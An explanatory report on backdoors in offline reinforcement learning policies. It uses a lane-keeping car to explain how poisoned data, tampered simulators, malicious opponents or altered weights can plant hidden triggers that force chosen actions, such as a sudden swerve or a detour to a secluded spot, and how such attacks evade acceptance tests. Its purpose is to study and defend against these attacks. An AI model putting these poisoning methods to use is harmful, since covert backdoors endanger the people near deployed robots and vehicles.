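# Security risks of pretrained offline reinforcement learning models: hidden triggers that override a policy's actions

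## How offline reinforcement learning relies on other people's data and models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from rewards, numbers that score how well each decision turned out. The program usually learns by trial and error, in the world or in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), it instead learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and does not act in its environment until training is over. The recordings often come from somebody else, and sometimes developers also adapt a model that somebody else trained. A malicious supplier of data or models could plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal enters the model's input.

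### A car that keeps its lane

A car that only has to stay in its lane can serve as an example. At each step, ten times a second, its computer receives an *observation* made up of camera images, the speed and the steering angle. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) uses the same mix of inputs. The computer then outputs an *action*, which is two numbers, one for the steering and one for the accelerator or brake. The *reward* is 1 if the car is inside its lane at the end of the step and 0 otherwise. A drive of 100 seconds has 1,000 steps, so its *return*, the sum of the rewards, is at most 1,000. A *trajectory* is the record of one drive, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. The *policy* is the trained model that maps an observation to an action. A *pretrained policy* is one that one party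 has trained and another uses or fine-tunes, which means training it further on their own data.

(The example is not far from real research. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, tested attacks on offline RL in four simulated tasks, and one of the four was keeping a car in its lane.)

In online RL the car would learn by driving. It would try its current policy, record the result, adjust the policy and drive again. The Farama Foundation, in *Announcing Minari* (2023), pointed out the obvious trouble: a car that learns from scratch among pedestrians is an unacceptable hazard. (Farama is a nonprofit that maintains open-source RL software.) Medicine has the same problem, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, consider it out of the question to treat patients with a half-trained policy. Offline RL starts instead from a dataset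 $\mathcal{D}$ that some *behaviour policy* has already produced. For the car, that could be a hundred human drivers, an older controller or a mixture that nobody documented. The goal does not change. The developer still wants the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, lets the developer count later rewards for less.

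### Why the policy has to stay near its recordings

A policy that only copied the recorded drivers could not outperform them. To do better, it has to act differently in some situations, so the training algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had done something else, and the data may not contain the answer. Levine and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty of offline RL. They call the underlying problem distributional shift, because a model trained on one distribution of situations and actions has to work on another.

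Offline reinforcement learning algorithms can misjudge actions that are missing from their data. If no recorded driver ever wrenched the wheel at motorway speed, the algorithm still estimates how good that action would be, but the estimate is a guess. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that such guesses can be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm that looks for the highest estimate will tend to pick guesses that are too high. In online training, the car would try the manoeuvre and leave the road, and the algorithm would lower its estimate. Offline training can't correct the estimate this way because the car never tries the manoeuvre. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that standard online algorithms "can fail catastrophically" on fixed data for this reason.

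Unrecorded situations cause trouble even for a policy that only copies. Levine and colleagues consider a copy of a perfect driver that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the recordings cover. A theorem shows that, over a drive of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert could also label the situations that the copy itself gets into, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 0.1, leaving out a constant. These are worst cases, in which one slip can carry the car towards the edge of the lane, where no recorded driver went. The error rate measured in recorded situations doesn't apply there, so the car may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive.

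Most remedies keep the policy near the data in one way or another. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists methods that tie the policy directly to the behaviour policy, methods that deliberately underestimate future rewards, and methods that train several models and penalise actions on which the models disagree. The general form of the first kind appears in work from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, subtract a penalty from the return for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the behaviour policy:

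$$J(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $D$ measures how far apart the two policies are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. For the usual choice of $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best policy has a known form, $\hat\pi(a\mid o)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\exp(A(o,a)/\beta)$, where the advantage $A$ is how much better action $a$ is than the reference policy's average. Because the two factors are multiplied, an action that the reference policy never takes in some situation also has zero probability under the best policy, however large its advantage. Real networks only approximate this, but the policy still mostly chooses among actions that appear in the records. Avoiding unrecorded actions therefore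 doesn't protect the policy when the records themselves are false.

### Three families of algorithm

Value-based methods learn a function $Q(o,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ after observation $o$. They fit it by making each estimate agree with the reward that followed plus the best estimate at the next step (primes mark the next step):

$$\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(o,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

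The policy then picks the action with the highest $Q$. Actor-critic methods train a separate policy (the actor) to choose actions that $Q$ (the critic) rates highly, and the actor's choice replaces the maximum in the formula. Taking the maximum introduces the bad guesses, so the offline versions differ mainly in how they limit it. Batch-constrained Q-learning restricts the actions the policy may consider. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains $Q$ to underestimate. TD3+BC only adds an imitation term to an existing online algorithm, as *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) describes. Implicit Q-learning avoids the maximum and estimates a situation's value from the better actions recorded in it.

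Behaviour cloning is plain imitation. It treats the recorded action as the right answer and raises its probability:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid o)\big].$$

This formula has no reward, so behaviour cloning is not strictly reinforcement learning, though offline RL papers routinely use it as a baseline or a component. It copies good and bad drivers alike, and the resulting policy is usually no better than the drivers, which is fine if they were experts.

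Sequence-model policies, such as the Decision Transformer, borrow the approach of language models and predict the next action from recent history. Their extra ingredient is the *return-to-go* $\hat R_t$, the sum of the rewards still to come. In training it comes from the record. In use, the operator sets a target (say, 1,000 for a perfect drive) and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, give the training objective as a reconstruction loss,

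$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(\hat a_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \hat a_t=\pi\big(a_{t-K:t-1},\,o_{t-K+1:t},\,\hat R_{t-K+1:t}\big)_t ,$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory of $T$ steps, $K$ is the length of the history, and $\ell$ measures the gap between the predicted and the recorded action. That is close to behaviour cloning with one more input. The rewards influence the policy only through $\hat R$.

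### What developers share

Academic work on offline RL has relied on D4RL, a benchmark from 2020. Its datasets record simulated robots running, navigating mazes and handling a pen, among other tasks. D4RL's repository had 1,475 stars and 296 copies ("forks") in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code. In 2023, the Farama Foundation announced that it would replace D4RL with Minari, a library through which anyone can download or upload offline RL datasets. Minari's versions of the D4RL datasets are reproductions, and not all of them match the originals, according to the foundation's *D4RL* page. Two teams that both trained "on D4RL" may therefore have used different files. Since December 2024, Minari has by default downloaded its standard datasets from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public, according to the foundation's *Release Notes*.

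The growth has been in real robot data. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, counted 1,145 robotics datasets on its site in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025. Robotics became the largest category there, ahead of text generation, which had about 5,000. By May 2026 the site held a million datasets of all kinds, and AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026) named robotics and reinforcement learning as the fastest-growing category. The datasets also cover driving, and include a large collection called Learning to Drive.

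Much of the robot data uses the format of LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, counted more than 16,000 datasets from over 2,200 contributors in September 2025. The Franka Panda, a costly industrial arm common in research, accounts for 588 datasets, with 1.9 million downloads and about 927,000 episodes, or roughly 1,600 per dataset. The SO-100, a hobbyist arm that costs about €225, accounts for 5,161 datasets but only 279,000 downloads and some 78,500 episodes, or about 15 per dataset. Cadene and colleagues attribute the lead of the expensive arms to centralised research collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories. A developer who takes data from the hub may therefore be trusting a large consortium or one person, and the library loads both in the same way.

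Developers also share finished policies this way. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.4.0* release added PI0.5 and GR00T N1.5, pretrained robot models from other developers, and in July 2026 NVIDIA announced that it was bringing the newer GR00T 1.7 to the library. These are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Hugging Face reports that developers with no institutional affiliation, many of whom adapt and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 17% of downloads across all types of model on its site before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Those figures are not specific to robotics, and downloads are a weak sign of use because automated systems inflate the counts.

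Most of this material is for imitation learning. The typical robot dataset consists of demonstrations in which a person steers the arm remotely, and the policy that users upload most to LeRobot is ACT, a small behaviour-cloning model. The library also supports two RL methods, but Cadene and colleagues note that users do not typically upload the resulting policies. Public hubs therefore show how readily roboticists reuse strangers' data and policies, but give little indication of how many of those policies were trained with offline RL.

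### Systems whose developers say they use offline RL

The clearest case is π∗0.6, the robot model of Amin and colleagues. Its developers pretrain it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many different robots, as in imitation learning, but they also train a value function to predict how close each moment is to success. They use this function to label which recorded actions brought the robot closer to success, and give the policy that label as an additional input. The method therefore borrows from both the value-based and the sequence-model family. They then fine-tune the model for each task and repeat the procedure on data from the robot's own attempts. The resulting policies made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging.

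In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues, a team that includes the robot maker AGIBOT, started with a pretrained vision-language-action model and trained it on a fixed dataset using a relative of implicit Q-learning. They then continued training with the same objective on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots at work. A single policy reached an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The team says explicitly that offline data alone was not enough, so offline RL served as a first stage of training.

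There is less evidence that anyone deploys offline RL in cars than in robots. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) applied CQL to Waymo's public driving data and obtained a more robust policy than the best imitation baseline, but this is a research result, not a report on a product. The lane-keeping car is an example of a plausible use of offline RL.

### From a public file to a working car

Suppose the car's developer decides to start from public files. Getting them takes almost no effort. Hugging Face's *Releasing physical AI data & models*, a guide for companies that publish through LeRobot, says that a dataset in the right format loads in one line of code and streams without a download. A developer who streams the data may never have a fixed copy that anyone could examine later. The guide also notes that other people's training scripts end up referring to the names publishers choose.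 Whoever controls a name can therefore influence what those scripts fetch.

The developer then tests the policy in a simulator and on a closed track to check that its return is as high as the publisher claimed. Gong and colleagues assume in their account of an attack that developers test only under normal conditions. This seems right for most acceptance tests, which measure whether the car keeps its lane on ordinary roads.

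Fine-tuning adapts the policy to the developer's own cameras and streets. It can take little data. Cadene and colleagues say ACT can perform well after training on as few as 50 real-world trajectories. At that scale, a single trajectory is 2% of the training set. Some developers will skip fine-tuning if the first test went well.

Engineers then have to install the policy in the vehicle, where it is one of several components. In LeRobot's design the policy can run on a separate computer and send short sequences of future actions over a network. Other code merges the overlapping sequences and passes the commands to the motors at a fixed rate. In the car, an engineer could also use this code to cap the steering angle, or leave it uncapped.

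Updates continue for as long as the car is in service. The publisher may release new weights, or the developer may retrain on data from cars already on the road. Wang and colleagues built their system around retraining. Robots send their experience to a central learner, which updates the shared policy and sends the new version to every robot in the fleet. Each round changes the policy that the developer originally tested and adds recordings that nobody had seen at the time of the test.

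## What a trigger-based action override is

An *action override* is a backdoor that makes a policy output a particular action that an attacker chose beforehand whenever a certain pattern, the *trigger*, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the policy behaves as an uncompromised policy would. In a lane-keeping car, for example, the attacker might choose full left steering. An acceptance test on ordinary roads shows how the car usually drives, so it wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

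An attacker needs a policy that meets both conditions. Any policy that hasn't been tampered with behaves normally when there is no trigger. A policy that always steers full left will also do so when the trigger appears, but no developer would install it.

### The two conditions as a formula

Dai and colleagues, who developed an override for sequence-model policies, combine the conditions in a single quantity that the attacker wants to make as small as possible:

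$$\min_{\tilde\pi}\ \sum_{o}\ \big\|\tilde\pi([a],[o]+\delta,[\hat R])_t-a^{\dagger}\big\|\;+\;\lambda\,\big\|\tilde\pi([a],[o],[\hat R])_t-\pi([a],[o],[\hat R])_t\big\|$$

The original policy is $\pi$ and the compromised one is $\tilde\pi$. Square brackets stand for the recent history of actions, observations and returns-to-go, and the subscript $t$ selects the action for the current step. The attacker adds the trigger $\delta$ only to the newest observation and wants the policy to output the action $a^\dagger$. The first term is the distance between the compromised policy's output on a triggered input and $a^\dagger$. The second term is the distance between the outputs of the compromised and original policies on the same clean input. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much normal behaviour counts. If $\lambda$ were 0, a policy that always output $a^\dagger$, like the car that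 always steers left, would be a perfect solution.

The formula does not include reward, so the attacker's action, such as following an exit lane off the motorway, can still score well on the task. "Normal" here means whatever the original policy does, including its mistakes.

Distance makes sense for the car because its actions are numbers. For policies that choose from a list (left, right, brake), *UNIDOOR* (2025) requires the policy to give the attacker's action the highest probability whenever the trigger is present. Its definition also allows several triggers, each with its own action, so one roadside sign could trigger "left" and another "brake".

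A trigger can also be something other than a sign. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that appear in a single step, such as a small patch in the camera image, from triggers that span several steps. For the car, a multi-step trigger might be a vehicle ahead that brakes and accelerates in a set rhythm.

In practice, both conditions hold only approximately. When Dai and colleagues randomly changed each part of the trigger by up to 10%, their attack still worked in 78% of tests on a simulated walking robot, compared with 98% for the exact trigger. The policy was also reacting to patterns similar to the trigger. Dai and colleagues note that these "pseudo triggers" may make a backdoor less stealthy, presumably because one could appear without an attacker.

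### One chosen action, or failure by any route

A *policy-level backdoor* also waits for a trigger, but then it makes the policy fail at its task, and the attacker doesn't care which actions that takes. The attack that Gong and colleagues tested is of this type. Their objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_o \mathrm{Dist}\big[\pi(o),\pi_n(o)\big]+\sum_o \mathrm{Dist}\big[\pi(o+\delta),\pi_w(o)\big],$$

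where $\pi_n$ is a policy that performs normally, $\pi_w$ is one that earns as little reward as possible, and Dist measures how far apart two policies' choices are. The single action $a^\dagger$ has given way to a whole bad policy, whose choice depends on the situation. In a left-hand bend, such a policy might steer right, and in a right-hand bend it might steer left. An action override would produce full left steering in both.

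(The target of a policy-level backdoor can also be a competent policy with a different aim. Dai and colleagues give the example of a car that drives to a hospital instead of a school, by whatever route.)

An action override gives the attacker finer control. Dai and colleagues describe three ways to use one against a self-driving car. The attacker could force a single abrupt turn at a crowded intersection, or trigger a series of harmless-looking actions that make the car miss its exit, take a side street and stop somewhere secluded. The attacker could also change the destination later by showing the triggers at different moments, without modifying the model again.

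A good average return is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the lane-keeping car averages 950 points per drive. In one drive out of 10,000, the trigger appears beside a lorry, and the car swerves and crashes halfway through. That drive loses about 500 points, which lowers the average over all drives by 0.05 points, too little for any acceptance test to detect. The reward counts only time in the lane, so a fatal crash loses no more reward than a long drift onto an empty hard shoulder. A developer can add a large penalty for collisions, but it will affect the test result only if the trigger appears during the test. A trigger that makes the car miss its exit may not reduce the reward at all, since the car never has to leave its lane. Yu and colleagues warn that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active.

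The intersection is only an illustration, and a heavy vehicle may not turn far in one step of the car's controller, which lasts a tenth of a second. In tests on simulated tasks, a policy that Dai and colleagues had compromised earned 0.866 of an uncompromised policy's return when the trigger was absent. This fell to 0.398 when the trigger appeared for a single step in every 50. Five consecutive triggered steps did little damage (0.766), but ten in a row reduced the figure to 0.018. Repeated overrides can therefore ruin the whole task, as a policy-level backdoor would, and the harm depends heavily on how long they last. Dai and colleagues also built a version in which one appearance of the trigger made the policy repeat the attacker's action for up to 15 further steps. Such an override ends at the latest when the trigger drops out of the policy's recent history, which covered 20 steps in their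 models.

### Problems that resemble an override

Small, deliberate changes to the input, called *adversarial perturbations*, can make a policy fail even if nobody has tampered with it. If a car swerves because of a sticker on a road sign, that alone doesn't prove tampering. The attacker finds these changes by looking for weaknesses left by ordinary training. An opponent's behaviour can also exploit such weaknesses. Dai and colleagues point to researchers who beat a superhuman Go program with a policy that steered the game into positions the program handled badly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls attacks of this sort evasion. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists evasion separately from poisoning, the corruption of training data. The distinction matters to buyers because a trustworthy supplier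 protects them well against planted overrides but hardly at all against evasion.

Poisoning can also make a policy worse in every situation, without a trigger. For example, a competitor might want the car to drive badly. Such a policy violates the requirement of normal behaviour, so the closed-track test has a fair chance of catching it.

Ordinary failure on unfamiliar input involves no attacker. A self-driving car trained on data without snow may act oddly in snow, but its actions will probably vary from one snowy scene to the next. An override produces the same action each time, so an identical reaction in very different scenes is a reason to suspect one, though not proof.

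An action override is stored in the policy's weights, the numbers the policy computes with. This distinguishes it from malicious code in a model file, which is a conventional software attack. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model, and this code can steal passwords or take over the computer even if the policy never chooses an action. A scanner can search for such code, but a file with none can still contain an action override.

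### The control test with clean policies

One can tell a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation by showing the same trigger to a poisoned policy and an unpoisoned one. Gong and colleagues did this in their four simulated tasks, with the trigger present for one step in every 20. Policies trained on clean data lost 3.3% of their performance on average, while those trained on poisoned data lost 27.4%. The losses were 1.3% and 17.2% in the driving task, and averaged 4.0% and about 31% in the three robot tasks.

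Both groups of policies were tested with the same trigger but trained on different data, so the poisoning accounts for most of the damage (roughly 24 of the 27 percentage points, if the two effects are additive). The comparison rules out the explanation that the trigger would confuse any policy. It is also evidence against ordinary failure on unfamiliar input, because the trigger was, if anything, less familiar to the clean policies, whose training data didn't include it.

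Poisoning might still have made the policies fragile in general, so that any unusual patch would disrupt them. Testing them with a different pattern of the same size would check this. The control also measures return rather than actions, which suits a policy-level backdoor. The matching test for an override would count how often a clean policy outputs the attacker's action when the trigger appears. Some clean policies will do so for good reasons, such as when the action is braking and the trigger appears near junctions. This count is especially useful for attacks like that of Dai and colleagues, which fit the trigger to the model, because a pattern chosen that way may partly work as an adversarial perturbation.

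Researchers can run such controls because they planted the backdoor themselves. The car's developer doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's action, and has no version of the policy without the backdoor to compare it with.

### Three measures

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered tests in which the policy outputs the attacker's action within a set tolerance $\varepsilon$. Dai and colleagues calculate it over $N=100$ episodes, with the trigger present at a single step $i_k$ in each episode $k$:

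$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big(\big|\tilde a_{i_k,j}-a^\dagger_j\big|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every component } j\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every component of the action $\tilde a$ has to match, which for the car means both the steering and the pedal. If the target steering value is 1.00 and the tolerance is 0.05, an output of 0.90 counts as a failure, even though the car still leaves its lane.

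*Clean-task performance* is the compromised policy's return without the trigger, divided by an uncompromised policy's return. Dai and colleagues cap it at 1, so a compromised policy that drives better than the original scores no higher than one that matches it.

The *trigger-induced drop in return* compares a compromised policy's return with and without the trigger. Gong and colleagues first rescale each return so that their worst policy for the task scores 0 and their best clean policy scores 1. One of their driving policies fell from 400 points to 207 under a 20-step trigger, a drop of 48% in raw points but 36% after rescaling, because the worst policy scored −143. Rescaling helps when returns can be negative, but it can exaggerate changes near the bottom of the scale. In a running task where the best clean policy scored 4,706, one policy was useless with or without the trigger, yet its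 fall from −300 to −325 was averaged in as a 34% drop.

The three measures can disagree completely. Imagine three compromised versions of the lane-keeping car, in a test where the uncompromised policy averages 950 points and the attacker wants full left steering:

| Invented policy | Return without trigger | Return with trigger | Attack success rate | Clean-task performance | Drop in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
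| Always steers full left | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Steers full left for one triggered step, then recovers | 940 | 930 | 98% | 99% | 1% |
| Weaves unpredictably after the trigger | 940 | 376 | 2% | 99% | 60% |

The car that recovers after one step is the only real action override in the table. Someone who looked only at the drop in return would dismiss it, because it lowers the return by just ten points on an empty road, but the same swerve beside a lorry could kill somebody. Ranking the cars by attack success alone would make the one that always steers left the worst threat, even though testing would catch it before release. The weaving car behaves like a policy-level backdoor, and a test for one particular action would miss it.

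*TooBadRL* (2025) reports that a competing attack method had an attack success rate of 78% on a simulated two-legged walker, but the attacked policy kept only 45% of normal-task performance.

Dai and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of attack success and clean-task performance, which rewards attacks that do well on both because it is close to 0 if either score is. In one set of runs, they applied the method of Gong and colleagues to a Decision Transformer. Attack success averaged 0.328 and clean-task performance averaged 0.581. The harmonic mean of those two averages would be 0.42, but Dai and colleagues report 0.000 because they calculate it for each run before averaging. At least one of the two scores was therefore close to 0 in every run, so no policy did moderately well on both, which the averages alone would not show.

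### Hard cases

Some policies meet both conditions even though nobody would call their maker an attacker. The word "backdoor" doesn't settle these cases. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, complain that researchers and the media use it casually and without a rigorous definition. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, says a system has a backdoor if someone intentionally included a way to trigger functions that subvert its expected security. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, requires a mechanism to meet three tests, which he calls intent, consent and access. For action overrides, intent and consent seem to be the right criteria. Overrides are usually secret as well, but the definition requires neither secrecy nor harm.

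An accidental correlation in honest data can produce similar behavior. Suppose one of the hundred drivers had a cracked windscreen, with the crack visible in a corner of every image from that car, and kept pulling over to the right to collect passengers. The trained policy may now steer right whenever an image has a similar line in that corner, and drive normally otherwise. This is a fault rather than an override, because nobody chose the action, but inspecting the policy may not reveal the difference. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who handled the data. A developer needs that evidence to decide whether to trust the supplier, but should reject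 the policy in either case, because anyone who discovers the reaction can trigger it by drawing a line on the lens.

To create an ownership watermark, the owner deliberately trains the policy to respond to a secret input with unusual actions, and can later use this response to prove that a copy is stolen. This fits both conditions closely, except that the purpose is to protect the owner's property. If the contract says that the policy contains a watermark, the buyer has agreed to it, even though the input stays secret. Without that disclosure, someone else can make the buyer's car act strangely, which is an override from the buyer's point of view, whatever the owner intended. The practical risk also depends on the input. A response to an image of pure static is unlikely to matter on a road, but a response to something that fits on a poster could.

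A documented emergency stop also makes the car do one fixed thing on a signal. Suppose the manual says that the car brakes when it detects a certain flashing light on a police vehicle. The maker intended this, but it isn't an override, because the operator knows about it, agreed to it and can test it. It may still be dangerous if the same light is on sale to anyone, because a buyer who has read the manual could stop the car on a motorway. A hidden trigger that only made the car brake gently would be an override even if it never hurt anyone, because a stranger would control the brakes without the operator's consent.

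## Who could compromise the model, and with what access

An attacker can plant an override before, during or after training, and different people have access at each stage. Dai and colleagues sort attacks on RL by these stages. The developer of the lane-keeping car also needs to know what each attacker can read and change, and how much they must know about the car. An override does nothing until its trigger appears, so somebody must also influence the car's input once it is on the road.

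### People who supply data

A data contributor needs very little access. Anyone can upload recordings to a public hub and fill them with whatever observations, actions and rewards they like. Contributors can read other public data but not the developer's code or model. They have to know the task and the format of the observations, and guess how much other data the developer will mix in.

Gong and colleagues attacked offline RL from this position, though with a policy-level backdoor rather than an action override. According to Dai and colleagues, the attack injected malicious trajectories at a poisoning rate of 10%, which they consider too high to be practical or stealthy. Whether it is too high depends on the size of the dataset. If the developer fine-tunes on 50 trajectories, 10% is five drives, which one person could record in an afternoon. For a model like π∗0.6, trained on tens of thousands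 of hours of demonstrations, 10% would be thousands of hours.

A dataset maintainer doesn't face this limit. The maintainer can alter any record, including other people's, and can publish a new version after users have checked the old one. A maintainer can also do anything a contributor can, so the results of Gong and colleagues apply to maintainers at least as strongly.

### A supplier of practice partners

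Some policies learn by playing with or against other policies. The car's developer might train in a simulator where the surrounding vehicles follow policies that someone else published. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies such a policy.

This attacker can't see the victim's observations, rewards or weights, and can influence the victim only through legal moves. Occasionally, the attacker plays a short sequence of trigger moves. If the victim responds as the attacker wants, the attacker loses on purpose for a while, so the victim learns that the response is rewarded. The attacker has to know the game well enough to train for it beforehand, but doesn't need to know the victim's learning algorithm or type of network. After deployment, any opponent who knows the trigger moves can play them, and in driving that opponent would be another car.

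The lay summary of *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu et al.) reports that the attacker corrupts "just 3% of the training data", activates the backdoor over 90% of the time and cuts the victim's performance by 80%. All three figures need explanation.

The 3% is the chance, at each step of ordinary play, that the opponent starts a trigger sequence, not a poisoning rate in the usual sense. Each sequence lasts several steps, and the deliberate losing adds more, so the attack affects more than 3% of the steps.

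Liu and colleagues tested 12 settings, combining three two-player Atari games, two learning algorithms and two types of network. The success rate ranged from 31% to 91%, with a mean of 57%, and exceeded 90% in one setting. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable in every pairing, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the delay between the victim's response and its reward.

The 80% drop requires an opponent who uses the trigger often. In the boxing game with the 91% success rate, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on trigger moves. At 10%, the score fell only to 67.9.

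The attack can also lower the victim's score in normal play, which might reveal it. In one version of Pong, a victim trained against the malicious opponent scored 15.3 without the trigger, compared with 18.9 for one trained against an honest opponent. Liu and colleagues argue that a defender would struggle to tell the two kinds of training apart because scores vary between runs. A loss of about a fifth still seems large enough for a careful developer to investigate, if they have an honest run for comparison.

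All of these victims learned online. In offline RL, the malicious partner would have to appear in the recordings, for example as another car on the road. It could respond to the recorded driver but not to the policy that the developer trains later. Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether the backdoor would still work under that limitation.

### A supplier of simulators

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls the simulator in which a policy learns. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore sees the policy's actions but cannot see or change its rewards. They can change what the policy observes and occasionally replace its chosen action with a random one.

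A supplier can't know in advance what task a customer will train for, so the attack has to work on any task. Rathbun and colleagues rely on the fact that acting at random is nearly always a bad idea. In symbols, a reasonable policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V_\pi(s)>\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mathcal{U}(A)}\big[Q_\pi(s,a')\big]$$

in every situation $s$. The left side is the expected return from following the policy. The right side is the expected return if the next action $a'$ is a uniformly random choice from the available actions $A$. If ignoring the trigger leads to a spell of random actions, the policy earns more by obeying it. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, when only reasonable policies can be optimal, the best policy in the tampered simulator always outputs the attacker's action on the trigger and is also a best policy for the original task.

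Real training only approximates the best policy, so the measurements matter more than the proof. With PPO, a common online algorithm, the attack succeeded 92% to 99% of the time on three simulated robot tasks and 98% to nearly 100% on four Atari games. With another algorithm, success fell to 74% in one setting. The attacker altered about 0.4% to 3.3% of individual training steps, counting both those with the trigger and those with random actions. Without the trigger, compromised models mostly performed close to normal, although a robot waiter scored 11% lower than an uncompromised one.

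Some features of these tests favoured the attacker. In the three simulated robot tasks, the trigger was an extra number appended to the observation, which a real robot's sensors wouldn't provide. In the tasks with continuous actions, the target action was always extreme, such as full acceleration, and any output within 0.2 of it counted as a success (in the two tasks with real robots, actions range from −1 to 1). Dai and colleagues found in their own attack that extreme actions were much easier to implant than moderate ones.

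Rathbun and colleagues then moved two compromised policies onto physical robots, with an object in the camera's view as the trigger. One robot drove into another at a miniature intersection, and the waiter robot spun round, hit a wall and dropped the ball it was carrying. The team believes this is the first RL backdoor to work on real hardware. The evidence is videos and speed records from individual runs in rooms they built to match the simulator, so it shows that the transfer can work but not how often.

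These experiments also used only online RL. A malicious simulator could still affect offline RL, because many offline datasets, including D4RL's, come from simulators. If the behaviour policy had learned in the tampered simulator, its recordings would contain the attacker's action after each trigger, and a policy that imitates them might learn the override too. This seems plausible to me, but I am extrapolating from the online results.

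### A training service or the policy's publisher

A company that trains the policy for the developer receives the data, the code and usually a description of the car. It can read and change everything until it delivers the weights. The publisher of a pretrained policy is in much the same position but may know less about any particular customer.

Most earlier research on RL backdoors assumes an attacker with this kind of access. In tests by Rathbun and colleagues, an older attack that reads and rewrites rewards during training succeeded 100% of the time on all four Atari games. Dai and colleagues argue that attacks during training are becoming impractical as sequence-model policies grow and cost more to train. This is a good argument about outsiders, who would have to pay for the training or break into it, but a weaker one about a training service, because the customer pays for the computation.

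A training service can also train a policy normally and then alter its weights just before delivery. Dai and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on offline RL.

### People with access to the finished weights

Someone who downloads a published policy can read and change every weight, then upload the altered policy under a similar name. They need to know the network's structure and input format, which normally come with the file.

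*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on policies for six Atari games. The attacker had no training, validation or test data and needed only minutes of computation. The attack success rate was at least 99% in every game. Performance without the trigger ranged from 85% to 100%, so in some games a buyer who knew the original policy's score might notice a difference.

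Dai and colleagues make similar assumptions for Decision Transformers and related models. Their attacker has the weights but not the original dataset, and modifies the policy using a small set of poisoned trajectories, which they put at 0.3% of trajectories. A low poisoning rate matters less to this attacker than to one who contributes data, because the buyer never sees the poisoned trajectories. They also assume that the attacker can alter the policy's observations while it is in use.

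An insider at the car company may have the same access to the weights, and also knows which tests the policy must pass and whether other code caps the steering angle. The insider could replace the weights file after the last test. The results on altered weights also apply to an insider, since the method doesn't depend on who holds the file.

### A supplier of software components

A software component can do harm during training or after it. Vyas and colleagues tampered with the rollout buffer, the part of a training library that stores recent experience until the algorithm learns from it. The altered buffer could read the experience passing through it and change observations and rewards. The component's supplier had to know which library the victim used, but needed no access to the victim's code. Since the component stays in the library, it can plant the backdoor again whenever the victim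 retrains with that library.

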